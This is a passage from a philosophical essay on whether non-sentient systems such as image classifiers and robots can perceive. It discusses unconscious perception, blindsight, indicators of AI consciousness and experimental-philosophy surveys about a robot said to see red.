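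Another of Phillips's examples shows more clearly what the two conditions require. Norman, Akins and Kentridge asked people to name the colour of a shape. Just before the shape appeared, they showed a coloured stimulus, which the shape then masked so that people could not detect it. The lighting in the display changed between the stimulus and the shape. The hidden stimulus matched the shape either in surface colour or in the light it sent to the eye, but not both. People answered about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched. Their visual systems must therefore have corrected for the change in lighting, which is called colour constancy, even though they were unaware of the hidden stimulus.

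Phillips accepts that this is arguably good evidence of unconscious objective representation. But the hidden colour may only have prepared the visual system to process the same colour again, and nobody could use it to choose anything.

Blindsight is nearly the reverse case. GY's answers are voluntary choices, so the information behind them seems to be available to him as a person, but there is less reason to think that blindsight involves constancy. Kentridge and colleagues found that another patient, DB, matched coloured stimuli on his blind side purely by wavelength and lacked even basic colour constancy. DeepCC, the network that named surface colours under changing light, therefore does better by Burge's criterion than DB's blind side. Blindsight may fail to be perception because it lacks constancy, whether or not perception needs consciousness.

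In other experiments, it is unclear whether the stimulus was really hidden. Mudrik and colleagues measured how long pictures took to become visible during flash suppression, and found that odd pictures, such as a basketball game with a watermelon in place of the ball, became visible sooner than normal ones. Phillips objected that odd pictures may simply be easier to detect once people start to see them. Block conceded that experiments of this type had inadequate controls, but thought this study probably avoided the problem because the researchers had matched the pictures for contrast and other simple features.

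He also cited a later masking experiment by Mudrik and Koch. A picture appeared for 33 milliseconds between two meaningless patterns, and participants then judged whether a second, clearly visible picture was weird. They were slower to judge a normal picture normal if the hidden picture had been odd, for example someone drinking from a football. The researchers counted only trials that participants rated "saw nothing".

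Selecting data in this way can be misleading. Suppose that a person sees just enough of the hidden stimuli to average 60% on a test of awareness. On a short test she will sometimes score 50% by bad luck, and researchers who keep only people with such scores will count her as unaware. Block relied on a study of hidden subtraction problems in which the researchers had excluded 60% of the participants as possibly aware, so some of those who remained were probably aware too. Block disputes that the conditions for this error were present, and he points out that Phillips needs a different objection to each kind of experiment. That is a fair complaint if the experiments support each other. But each objection concerns one of the conditions on unconscious perception, and none of the experiments clearly meets all of them.

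### Conscious states and sentient creatures

A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A creature is sentient if it can have such states, even if many of its states are unconscious. If Block is right, a state can be perceptual without being conscious. It doesn't follow that a creature could perceive without being sentient, because everyone in these experiments is sentient. GY, for example, sees normally on his left, understands the instructions and has decided to cooperate.

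GY's unconscious states might count as perceptual only because of how they are connected with the rest of a conscious mind. John Searle held a view of this kind about mental states in general. He thought that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. No experiment on people can refute this kind of view, since people always have conscious minds. An image classifier that isn't sentient has no connections of this sort. So blindsight removes one reason for denying that the classifier perceives, that its states are all unconscious, but gives no positive reason to think that it does.

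Even if Phillips won this debate and all human perception turned out to be conscious, this might only be a fact about how human brains work. All known mammals have hearts, but one could still ask whether a machine with a pump would have circulation. To decide whether a system that is never conscious could perceive, we need an argument about what perception is.

Burge's view implies that consciousness isn't part of what makes perception about the world. Eilan (2015) reconstructs the reasoning in *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*. A state is about a particular tomato because the tomato caused it, and it is accurate if the tomato is as the state represents it to be. An unconscious state could represent whatever a conscious state represents, and a causal link to a tomato doesn't make a state conscious. So one can explain completely how perception is about the world without mentioning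 consciousness, though consciousness may also be present.

Eilan replies that this account leaves out how consciousness lets people know which property they are seeing. Suppose you see a red table, and a sceptic asks how you know that the property you see is redness and not some other property that is related to its neighbours exactly as redness is to orange and purple. A description of the relations can't separate the two. The natural answer is that you know because redness is right there in front of you, and you can say "*that* property". Someone with blindsight may guess the colour correctly, but she can't give this answer because nothing is present to her.

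Her argument depends on how consciousness puts you in touch with redness. If your experience were just an effect of redness on you, she argues, another property with the same structure could have had that effect, and you couldn't tell from the experience which property had caused it. She therefore favours a relational view, like the naive realism described earlier, on which the thing you see is part of the experience. On this view, conscious seeing is about the world in a way that no internal state of a person or a classifier could be.

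Her sceptic's question is a good one to ask about DeepCC. The network's fourth layer arranged colours much as people do, but two properties with the same structure would share that arrangement. A theorist like Dretske could answer that the states represent surface colours because training gave them the function of indicating those colours. This would explain what the states are about, but it wouldn't give the network knowledge of what they are about, and Eilan's argument concerns knowledge. Her argument therefore seems to show that conscious perception has a special value for the perceiver, not that perception requires consciousness. She could insist that perception must provide this kind of knowledge, but many animals probably perceive without being able to answer a sceptic.

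Block thinks that unconscious perception is a problem for naive realism. He argues that unconscious seeing, if it occurs, must consist in representing things, and that conscious seeing must too, since it is fundamentally the same kind of state. Phillips answers that a naive realist could treat unconscious seeing as a relation to objects too. Personal relationships help to make a good life good, but people with bad lives can also have them. Similarly, a relation to a tomato could help to explain what a conscious experience is like and still occur without consciousness. So a naive realist could hold that a machine can stand in this relation, though she would have to say what the relation is when nobody is aware of anything.

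Schellenberg (2019), in *Perceptual Consciousness as a Mental Activity*, connects perception and consciousness through abilities. She holds that what it is like to see a white cup consists in using capacities to tell white from other colours and to single out an instance of it. Someone who hallucinates a cup uses the same capacities without anything to single out. Networks can tell colours apart, but on her view this alone doesn't make them conscious, because she says that people use many such capacities without any effect on their experience. She also describes the capacities as mental ones that depend on how an organism responds to its environment. Her view explains what conscious perception consists in, but it doesn't specify which discriminating systems have it.

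### Who perceives in a classifier

The requirement that a perceptual state belong to an individual raises the question of whether a classifier is an individual, even if perception doesn't require consciousness. In people, we can distinguish what the person does, such as reaching for a cup, from what a subsystem does, such as narrowing the pupils. We can't draw this distinction in a classifier, because it has no body or goals, it retains nothing from one picture to the next, and everything it computes leads to the same list of scores.

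The requirement is supposed to separate perceivers from mere parts, so it makes more sense to compare the classifier with a visual system that belongs to no individual than to treat the whole program as the individual and the label as its decision. If the program were the individual, every activation that affects the label would be available to it, and the requirement would exclude almost nothing. Even a camera that corrects its own colours would pass. Comparing the classifier with a visual system also fits well with Phillips's reading of the masking experiment, on which an objective representation in a visual system isn't enough for perception if no individual can use it.

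If perceiving requires a perceiver, it isn't obvious how to count perceivers in artificial systems. One set of weights may be running on a thousand phones at once. There might be a thousand perceivers, or one, or the phones might be better candidates than the program.

The question is easier to answer for a robot. Suppose a robot picks tomatoes, recharges when its battery is low and keeps a map of the greenhouse. On its way to the charger, its camera detects a ripe tomato. If the resulting state can only make the gripper close when the tomato is within reach, the state works like a reflex. But if the robot records the tomato's position, recharges first because the battery is nearly empty, and then comes back for the tomato, the same state has served two goals and affected a choice between them. This is close to what Burge means by availability to central, coordinating agency, and the robot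 is a system that the state can belong to, even though its image classifier could be identical to one that only labels photographs.

Some programs fall in between, such as a vision-language model that works through a task over several hours, keeps notes and chooses its next step. It has something like a goal and a memory, but no body. If a body matters only because it gives a system choices, such a program might do without one. But if a body matters because the individual has to be somewhere in relation to the things it perceives, as Jackson's later account of experience suggests, a program that receives pictures from no particular place would still lack that relation.

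The farmer chose the robot's goals, but this doesn't show that they aren't also the robot's own, since she also chose what her dog should learn to herd. A stronger objection is that the robot doesn't care whether it reaches the charger, and that only a creature that can fare well or badly has goals of its own. Anyone who accepts this, and thinks that only sentient creatures can fare well or badly, makes sentience a condition on perception again, through the requirement that a perceiver be an individual. Burge doesn't do this, since he counts simple animals as individual perceivers without asking whether they are conscious. He would still exclude the robot, because he requires functions that evolved.

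### Organised representations as a sign of consciousness

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, derives 14 indicators of consciousness from the leading scientific theories and proposes looking for them in AI systems. Each indicator is a feature of how a system processes information, so researchers can look for it in a program without asking the program what it experiences. The more indicators a system has, the stronger the case that it is conscious. The method relies on the paper's working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.

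Two of the indicators come from recurrent processing theory, according to which a visual state becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. The first is that a system has this kind of feedback. The second is that it produces organised, integrated perceptual representations, which bind features to objects and place the objects in a scene. Other indicators are that the system monitors its perceptual representations to separate reliable ones from noise, pursues goals flexibly, and uses a model of how its own actions change what it senses.

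A classifier such as ResNet-50 lacks most of these indicators, including feedback and, in its label scores, binding. The signal that connects patches of the same object in DINOv2 is a partial step towards the second indicator. A robot might have the indicators that involve goals and action. The 2023 report concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical obstacle to building one with these indicators. Its successor, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), keeps the method and presents the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower our confidence, not as proof.

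On this approach, finding organised perceptual representations in a system gives some reason to think it is sentient. Suppose we initially give a system a 1% chance of being sentient, and that sentient systems are three times as likely as others to have such representations. Finding them would raise the chance to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a finding can be evidence of sentience and still leave sentience very improbable.

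If perceptual states had to depend on a sentient creature, as Jackson's sense-data do, we would have to know that a system was sentient before we could call any of its states perceptual. We could not then use its perceptual states as evidence that it was sentient. Butlin, Long and colleagues avoid this circularity only because they use "perceptual" for something researchers can identify from how a system processes its input. Someone who accepts Jackson's condition can still use their indicator under another name, such as "organised sensory processing". The disagreement is then partly about a word, but it affects whether researchers have to establish sentience first.

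Blindsight is relevant to how much weight the indicator deserves. GY reports no shapes on his blind side, and DB's tests suggest that he could not combine lines into shapes there either. So the damage that removed ordinary visual awareness also removed organised representation, as one would expect from recurrent processing theory. Victor Lamme, who developed the theory, has cited blindsight as evidence that visual awareness depends on feedback to the primary visual cortex. The odd pictures could be evidence against this link between awareness and organised representation, because a visual system has to relate the football to the person's mouth to register that someone is drinking from it. If people really do this with a picture they don't see at all, then organised representations can occur without consciousness even in a human brain, and finding them in a machine would be weaker evidence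 that it is sentient.

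## A robot said to see red: what people say when asked

The dispute about whether only sentient creatures can perceive is partly about how to use the word "see". If people apply it only to creatures that have experiences, then someone who says that an unconscious robot sees a red box is misusing it. Experimental philosophers study such questions by asking people what they would say about short stories. *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2010) used a story about a robot that moves coloured boxes.

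### Jimmy and Timmy

Each participant read about either a simple robot called Jimmy or an ordinary undergraduate called Timmy. In one story, the character had to pick out the red box from a red, a blue and a green one and put it in front of a door, and succeeded. In the other, the character got an electric shock from the red box and didn't try to move it again. Sytsma writes in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that the picture of Jimmy resembled Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s. A later version of the story gives Jimmy a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms.

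Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", or the same question about Timmy, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Of the 671 people who completed the survey online, Sytsma and Machery excluded 68, some because they took "see red" to mean "is angry" or thought that someone was operating the robot by remote control. They counted 372 of the rest as philosophers, meaning that they had some graduate training in philosophy or had majored in it, or were doing so. The other 231 were not philosophers, though the published group sizes add up to 228. These are the average answers, with the size of each group in brackets:

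| | Philosophers | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Timmy saw red | 5.90 (92) | 5.98 (55) |
| Timmy felt pain | 6.44 (84) | 6.15 (62) |
| Jimmy saw red | 3.48 (96) | 5.15 (52) |
| Jimmy felt pain | 2.02 (100) | 2.54 (59) |

Philosophers tended to deny that the robot saw red, while other people tended to say that it did. On every other question, the two groups fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint.

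Many philosophers think it is obvious to everyone that seeing red and feeling pain are both conscious states. Sytsma and Machery reasoned that, if so, people without training in philosophy should deny both states to a simple robot. Since these people denied only the pain, Sytsma and Machery concluded that non-philosophers don't think of seeing as a conscious state in the philosophers' sense. They added that the robot and the student behave the same way, so behaviour can't explain why people gave different answers about them.

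The groups differ less than this suggests. The philosophers' average rating for whether the robot saw red was only half a point below "not sure", and they too were more willing to attribute seeing than pain to it, by about 1.5 points compared with 2.6 for other people. The argument also assumes that anyone with the philosophers' concept would think that a simple robot has no conscious states. A few people are born unable to feel pain but have normal sight. A participant could have thought that Jimmy was like them, with visual experiences but no pain, and would then have given the answers that Sytsma and Machery take as evidence that people lack the concept.

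### Seeing as detecting

According to Sytsma's *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018), the most prominent objection is that participants took "see" in a purely informational way. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* also distinguishes an informational reading of the word from an introspective one. On the informational reading, Jimmy saw red if it picked up information about the colour through its camera, whereas the introspective reading requires an experience of red. People who took the word in the informational way could agree that Jimmy saw red without taking a view on whether it was conscious.

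The spread of the answers is evidence against one version of this objection, in which some people took the informational reading and answered 7 while the rest took the introspective reading and answered 1. For the average to be 5.15, about 69% would have had to answer 7, and the standard deviation would have been about 2.8. It was actually 1.85, so the answers weren't split between the two ends of the scale. The spread doesn't rule out the possibility that nearly everyone took the informational reading.

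Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people had said "saw" because the question gave them no other way to acknowledge that the robot had processed the colour. They told the story with a green box and let people tick any of five statements that seemed right, including "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". Seven of 25 people (28%) ticked "saw" for the robot, compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for the student.

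Sytsma found the second figure suspicious. Timmy is a normal person who moves the correct box, yet over 40% of participants didn't tick that he saw green, and half didn't tick that he detected it. Perhaps people were reluctant to tick several statements that seemed to mean the same thing. It may also have sounded odd to say that someone saw "green" when other statements on the list were about "the green box".

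He repeated the experiment with larger groups, a blue box and only people with little or no training in philosophy. 42% ticked "saw" for Jimmy and 67.5% for Timmy. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half ticked it for Jimmy. When he also moved the statement to the top of the list, the share rose again, to about the same as for "detected". Finally, he removed "detected" from the list. His reported test statistic implies that 44 of 64 people, or 69%, then ticked "saw".

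These results make it unlikely that people say "saw" only for want of a better word, because they could have ticked "located" or "identified" instead. They don't show that people mean anything more by "saw" than "detected". Sytsma suggests that people tend to treat the two words as synonyms in this story, in which case they would tick both. But if "saw" meant only "detected", people should have applied it to Jimmy as readily as to Timmy, since both moved the right box. In Sytsma's first rerun, the gap was still about 25 percentage points, so some people may think that seeing takes more than Jimmy has, though the experiment doesn't show what.

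Another critic, Brian Talbot, objected that the original answers were quick reactions and that only considered judgements would be relevant. Sytsma and Machery replied with three more studies. In the first, people took a short test of whether they tend to go with the first answer that comes to mind, and their scores were unrelated to what they said about the robot. In the second, people took this test before answering about the robot, to put them in a reflective frame of mind. In the third, they read the story from a very poor printout, which is supposed to make people think harder. Most people still said that Jimmy saw blue, although for the second study Sytsma gives this result only for those who had answered at least one test question correctly.

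### Asking about experience directly

Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the original study across cultures. According to Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, they also asked some participants whether the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain", to try to rule out the informational reading. People without philosophical training were again likely to accept that the robot experienced red but reluctant to accept that it experienced pain.

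This would be important evidence if these people meant by "experiencing red" what philosophers mean, but Sytsma and Machery had warned in 2010 that they probably don't. They pointed out that an experience, in everyday English, is usually a significant encounter, such as meeting a bear in the woods. They used this point to dismiss a critic who thought people would deny that Jimmy experiences red, but it is an equally good reason not to rely on people's agreement that Jimmy does.

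Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, tried to avoid the problem by first explaining to participants what an "experiencer" is. He told them that each of us has an inner life, that there is something it is like to be us, and that neither is true of a thermostat or a burglar alarm. He concluded that ordinary people do have a notion of what experiences are like, but one that treats it as something physical. Wyrwa objects that participants who have just read such an explanation are applying a concept the experimenter has taught them. Their answers therefore no longer show what they thought beforehand, but without an explanation of what experimenters mean by experience, they may understand the question differently.

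The basic finding has held up better than any explanation of it. According to Wyrwa, the XPhi Replicability Project, which selected 40 experimental philosophy studies to repeat, again found that people without philosophical training were more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

### Pleasant smells and pains in the body

Sytsma and Machery first explained the difference between people's answers about red and pain by what they called valence. A state has valence if it is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever is in it. People might deny the robot any state with valence, whether or not the state is conscious. Pain has valence, but seeing red usually doesn't.

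They tested this with smells and anger. People without philosophical training gave Jimmy an average of 3.06 for feeling anger and 3.89 for smelling banana. The banana score wasn't significantly different from "not sure". Another study compared banana and vomit with isoamyl acetate, a chemical whose name meant nothing to most people. Jimmy scored 4.11 for banana, 4.15 for vomit and 5.31 for isoamyl acetate, about the same as for red. People who don't know whether a smell is pleasant can't use its valence to judge whether Jimmy smells it.

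Isoamyl acetate smells of bananas, so the participants must have been responding to its name. An unfamiliar chemical name might suggest something a laboratory instrument detects, and people may have asked themselves what a robot is built to do rather than what would be pleasant for it. The statistics are also weak. Isoamyl acetate scored significantly higher than the other two smells, but the effect of the kind of smell was not significant in the analysis that included both the robot and the student.

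Sytsma reconsidered this explanation in *Revisiting the Valence Account* (2013) and has since replaced it with what he calls the naive account. On this account, people think of colours as properties of objects and of pains as located in the body, and don't think of either as states of mind. They would then accept that Jimmy sees the red on the box but deny that it feels pain, because they think there is no pain in its metal arm.

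Some of the evidence Reuter reviews supports this. He and Sytsma told participants about badly injured soldiers who say they feel nothing until the battle is over. About 70% chose the statement that such a soldier has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it, over the statement that he has no pain. The evidence about colour is more divided. In one experiment, a human says that a tomato is red and an alien says that it is not. Only 47% of participants thought that one of them had to be right. A later team criticised the method and found that 72% of its own participants treated colours as belonging to objects.

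The naive account also doesn't easily explain the banana result. People presumably think that the smell of a banana is in the air, just as red is on the box, so they should have been as willing to say that Jimmy smelled banana as that he saw red. They may have doubted that the robot had anything to smell with, but then the explanation again depends partly on what they think a robot can do.

### Surveys about AI

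Many surveys about machine minds follow a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, in which over 1,200 people compared the mental capacities of humans, animals, a robot and God. Their answers fell into two groups, which the researchers called "agency" (including planning and remembering) and "experience" (including hunger, fear and pain). The study didn't ask about seeing colours.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, used this scheme with people recruited at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated AI in general 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. They then chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion made with the app Replika, and rated it 3.92 and 2.29. Banks and Li's examples of "experience" are all feelings, such as pain, joy and hunger. The low ratings therefore show that people doubt that an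 AI feels anything. We can't infer that they would also deny that it sees a photograph, because the participants in 2010 said that the robot saw red even though they denied that it felt pain.

We can't assume their answers about Jimmy apply to image classifiers either. Jimmy found a red box and moved it, and some people may say "see" because the robot moved the box, whereas a classifier only outputs a label. Attitudes may also have changed since 2010, now that many people talk to programs that describe pictures.

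### What common usage can settle

Wyrwa thinks this line of research has failed to show that people lack the philosophers' concept of consciousness. Seeing red and feeling pain are both conscious, but they also both happen automatically and carry information that may matter for survival. To find out whether people group states by whether they are conscious, researchers would have to ask about many more kinds of state, including thoughts, mental images and some states that philosophers regard as unconscious. This is a serious objection to Sytsma and Machery's conclusion, but it matters less here, because whether the word "see" requires sentience is a narrower question than whether people have a general concept of consciousness.

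The experiments give some reason to think that a perceptual state need not depend on a sentient creature the way Jackson's sense-data do. If most people think that Jimmy has no experiences and still say that it sees red, then common usage doesn't support that condition, and someone who accepts it would need another argument. But people may have said that Jimmy saw red because they thought it had visual experiences. A more direct test would be to tell participants that the robot has no experiences of any kind and then ask whether it sees the box.

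People may also use "see" more strictly about themselves. GY, for example, hardly ever reported *seeing* anything on his blind side. If "see" requires awareness when people report their own vision but not when they describe what a robot does, then common usage supports Jackson's condition only in the first case.

Even a clear result about the word "see" wouldn't show what kind of state the robot is in. The story about Jimmy is equally consistent with a robot that compares each pixel's colour values with a fixed threshold and one that corrects for the light as DeepCC does. The first robot would pick the wrong box under a coloured lamp. Burge's constancy test would separate the two, but the participants couldn't tell which of them Jimmy was. So neither the philosophers' 3.48 nor the other people's 5.15 is evidence about the processing between Jimmy's camera and its arms.
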